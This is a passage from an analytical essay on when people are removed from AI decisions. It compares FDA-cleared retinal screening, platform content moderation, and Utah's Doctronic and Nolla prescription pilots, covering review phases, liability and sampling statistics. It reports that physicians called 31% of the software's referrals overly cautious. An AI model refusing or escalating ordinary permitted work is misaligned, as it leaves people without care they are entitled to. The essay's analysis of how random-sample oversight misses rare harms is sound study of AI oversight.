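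One of them, a consultant on underwater robots for energy companies, wanted to keep people in the loop at first and then "incrementally release the human". He had seen engineers hurry on one project, where they gave a $5 million robot more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The robot went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its fail-safe. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that the law rather than the technology keeps a person responsible for lethal decisions, and he expected the law to change quickly in a war.

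| Speaker | Kind of statement | What the speaker may gain | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, Goldman Sachs, March 2025 | Report of current practice | Reassured clients | The bank dropping its checkers for sensitive work |
| Thygesen, Docusign, March 2025 | View of what ought to happen | Docusign sells software for signing documents | No measurement alone, though evidence that checkpoints add errors would weaken it |
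| Kazmier, Banyan, 2026 | Forecast, based on capability | Customers for software that people operate | A large company leaving a whole process to AI |
| Chen, electricity, August 2024 | Report of what held utilities back | Funding for research on trustworthy AI | Utilities that trusted the tools but still didn't adopt them |
| Utah Medical Licensing Board, April 2026 | View of what ought to happen, based on a safety claim | Most signatories are doctors, whose work is at stake | For the safety claim, a trial in which patients did as well without review |
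| Whyte, doctors' association, October 2026 | Forecast about capability | He represents doctors | AI meeting doctors' standards in an independent test |
| Energy consultant, spring 2026 | View of what ought to happen, with a forecast of gradual release | Work designing the gradual release | Companies keeping full approval long after the systems had proved reliable |
| Defence architect, spring 2026 | Report of the law, with a forecast | Fewer limits on what his employer can sell | A long war in which the law stayed the same |

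A prediction can be true even if the person making it stands to gain from it, and people who want to remove the human have interests too. Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded the company behind Utah's prescription software, called the software "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The pilot's published results don't come close to supporting that claim.

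Some of the predictions are also too vague to test. Kazmier may mean only that companies will always want someone able to step in, which hardly anything could refute. If he means that someone will approve each decision, Zalando's pricing software is already a counterexample. The practitioners quoted by Bosch and colleagues gave no dates for the move to supervision, and the researchers didn't count how many expected it. The researchers also recruited partly through their own professional networks and asked about generative AI in software, so the interviews are a better guide to how experts in that field think than to what hospitals or courts will do.

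The American College of Physicians (ACP) took a position that is easier to test. It urged Utah's board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective, with physicians still overseeing them and someone accountable.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, is the retinal screening tool that the FDA allows to work without a doctor. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. Works in Progress lists the conditions for its use. The patient must be an adult with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The clinic must supply two photographs centred on the macula, the middle of the retina, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the image, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

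These conditions replace some of what a human reviewer would do. A doctor doesn't have to check whether each photograph is usable, because the software has to do that before it gives an answer. Such rules are easy to write for one disease and one kind of photograph, but would be much harder to write for a chest scan, which might show any of hundreds of problems.

The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, has promised to compensate clinics and carries product liability insurance. The promise puts the cost on the company that can fix the software, rather than on a doctor who signed the result. But a clinic that departs from the FDA label, for example by photographing a patient who already has a diagnosis, takes the risk itself. And because the company pays the clinic, a patient who loses her sight would still have to bring a claim.

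A needless referral gives the patient an unnecessary appointment. A missed case is more serious, because untreated retinopathy can cause blindness. But the disease usually develops slowly, so the next screening may find it if the patient comes back. People also still work before and after the software's decision, since somebody takes the photographs and a specialist examines the patients it refers.

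### Moderating posts

Machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Works in Progress. These decisions are broad, since a platform's rules may cover everything from spam to threats, in dozens of languages.

Platforms let software make moderation decisions mainly because of the volume. Suppose a platform makes ten million decisions a day and a reviewer can make 500, which gives her just under a minute for each. Without software, the platform would need 20,000 reviewers working each day. If software made 94% of the decisions, the platform would need 1,200.

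The percentages don't measure accuracy, and they count obvious spam the same as a disputed political joke. If the software handles the easy posts, people could still make most of the difficult judgments, even at 98%.

People also have to review appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, and bars them from settling those complaints by automated means alone. If users contested 1% of the 9.4 million automated decisions in the example, reviewers would have 94,000 appeals a day. At five minutes each, these would take about 980 people working eight-hour days, nearly as many as the platform employs to make first decisions.

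Appeals work best for posts that the software wrongly removed, because the user knows her post is gone. A harmful post that the software wrongly cleared may go unnoticed. Even a successful appeal helps little if the post announced a protest that has already taken place.

Unlike the maker of the retinal software, platforms haven't had to promise anyone compensation, because American law largely protects them from lawsuits over what they leave up or take down.

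### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The software handles only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle, and the software checks the details against Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. It then asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a physician.

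In Utah's pilot of Doctronic's software, AI was to renew prescriptions without a doctor only in later phases, although news coverage described it as already doing so. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out three phases. In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In Phase Three, physicians check only a random sample. Seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase One, and Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle acknowledged that there were "still humans in the loop", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

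The licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot at once, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about Phase One, but it gave the board no reason to think that Phase Three would be safe.

### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare also reports the pilot's first results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate.

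Out of 1,000 requests, that would be 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and the second would approve all but about 22 of those. The review would prevent roughly those 22 renewals, though a refusal by two physicians doesn't prove that a renewal would have done harm. The 97% agreement rate is also generous, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned and so could raise the rate but never lower it.

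The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. They judged each case from the information the software had collected, although they could ask for more. A physician in this position may catch a mistake in reasoning but has little of the outside knowledge that helped child-protection workers. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, which would give both the software and the physician more information.

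When the software passed clinical cases to a physician instead of renewing, physicians called 31% of the referrals overly cautious. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

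A small Phase One can't rule out rare dangers. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians were to review the software's output for the first 250 patients, across 192 drugs, an average of little more than one patient per drug. Becker's Hospital Review gives a stricter rule of 250 prescriptions for each class of drug. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

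Random checks in Phase Three would have a similar weakness. Suppose the software issues 1,000 renewals in a month, one of which is dangerous, and physicians check 100. They have a one-in-ten chance of seeing the dangerous one, and the patient may have taken the medicine before they do.

The software should be compared with what doctors do now. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, while the board describes each renewal as a fresh clinical assessment. Each has reasons to favor its own description. If Doctronic is closer to the truth, software that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement even if it makes some errors. A trial comparing patients' health under the two arrangements would be far more useful than agreement rates.

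### Who answers for a renewal

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. Patients keep their right to sue, and the company must protect the state agencies from claims. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

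A clinician's name still appears on the renewal. If she only lends her name and doesn't deal with the patient, the agreement protects her from discipline by the state's licensing division. This is close to the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the nearest professional is shielded and the company carries the responsibility. The name on the prescription is also rather misleading, because patients might reasonably think the named clinician had considered their case.

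Utah has since gone further. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots, which the state announced on October 5. One company's software will refill prescriptions, another's will plan pelvic-floor exercises, and Nolla Health's will write new prescriptions for acne, choosing only from eight creams and gels. A physician reviews Nolla's prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews them weekly, after they have gone out, and then checks at least 10% once a month. HealthDay reports that this time the licensing board met the company beforehand and chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

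Nolla's software makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's, because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Letting software decide more is easier to justify when its mistakes do little damage, and a mistake by Nolla's usually causes redness or dryness, whereas wrongly renewing a blood-pressure drug could put someone in hospital.

### What the removals have in common

| Condition | Retinal screening | Content moderation | Doctronic's renewals |
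|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes, one disease | No, many kinds of post and rule | Yes, repeat prescriptions from a fixed list |
| Checkable input | Yes, the software rejects poor photographs | Partly, because the post may depend on its context | Partly, because the software can't verify the patient's answers |
| Reversible or cheap errors | Mostly, if the patient returns | Often, but not always in time | Depends on the drug and the patient |
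| A party that accepts liability | The manufacturer, within the label | No, but there is little liability | The company, with insurance |
| Volume beyond human capacity | No | Yes | No, though many Utah counties are short of doctors |

None of the three clearly meets every condition. In moderation, volume alone seems to have been enough to remove people from the final decision, even though the task is broad and nobody promises compensation. Retinal screening has no such volume, but it has the tightest limits on what the software may decide. Lack of time can have the same effect as volume, as with the protective relays on the power grid. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same point about weapons, saying he had never heard anyone oppose using AI to intercept incoming missiles, or propose letting it decide to launch nuclear ones.

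The conditions are a better guide to when organizations can defensibly remove people from a decision than to when they actually do. Michigan let its MIDAS system accuse people of fraud without human review, even though someone falsely accused could lose their wages. An organization can remove people simply because it is cheaper, especially if somebody else bears the consequences of the mistakes.

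In all three cases, people still handle exceptions, such as blurred photographs, appeals and complicated prescriptions. This fits the interviewed practitioners' expectation that people will approve fewer ordinary decisions and supervise more. But some of that supervision gives people little control over individual decisions. A physician who reads a sample of last month's prescriptions can improve the software, but she can't stop a particular prescription before the patient takes it.

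### What better models change

The rapid progress of AI in 2025 and 2026 weakens predictions that people will stay because AI is not capable enough. The scan-reading software that checks for 14 conditions suggests that a tool no longer has to be limited to one finding to be accurate. More accurate tools also leave a reviewer less to add, and faster tools can produce too much for people to review each item, as happened with code at the company that doubled its output.

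Better models have less effect on the other conditions. A more capable model may detect contradictions in a patient's answers, but it has no information about a symptom she leaves out. It also doesn't make a wrongful dismissal easier to undo. Insurers and regulators would still pose obstacles in radiology, though Works in Progress allows that sharp gains in capability could change that. Insurers and regulators would both need evidence that errors had become rare.

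That evidence gets harder to collect as the software improves. An automotive architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues aims for at most one failure in 100 million hours, and says that methods for demonstrating safety are two to four steps behind the products. To show that rate with 95% confidence from driving alone, a company would need about 300 million hours without a failure. That is over 34,000 years for one car, or more than three years for 10,000 cars, driving nonstop.

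Rules may change before there is enough evidence to judge the change. Utah needed only an agreement with one company to set aside its licensing requirements, so the fact that the law required a doctor was a poor basis for predicting that one would stay. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and could be extended once by up to a year, which leaves little time to look for rare harms. The software may also change during that time. After physicians found it overly cautious, Oskowitz said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it does, the rates at which physicians and the software agreed in the first five months will describe a more cautious system than the one that would run without a doctor's approval.
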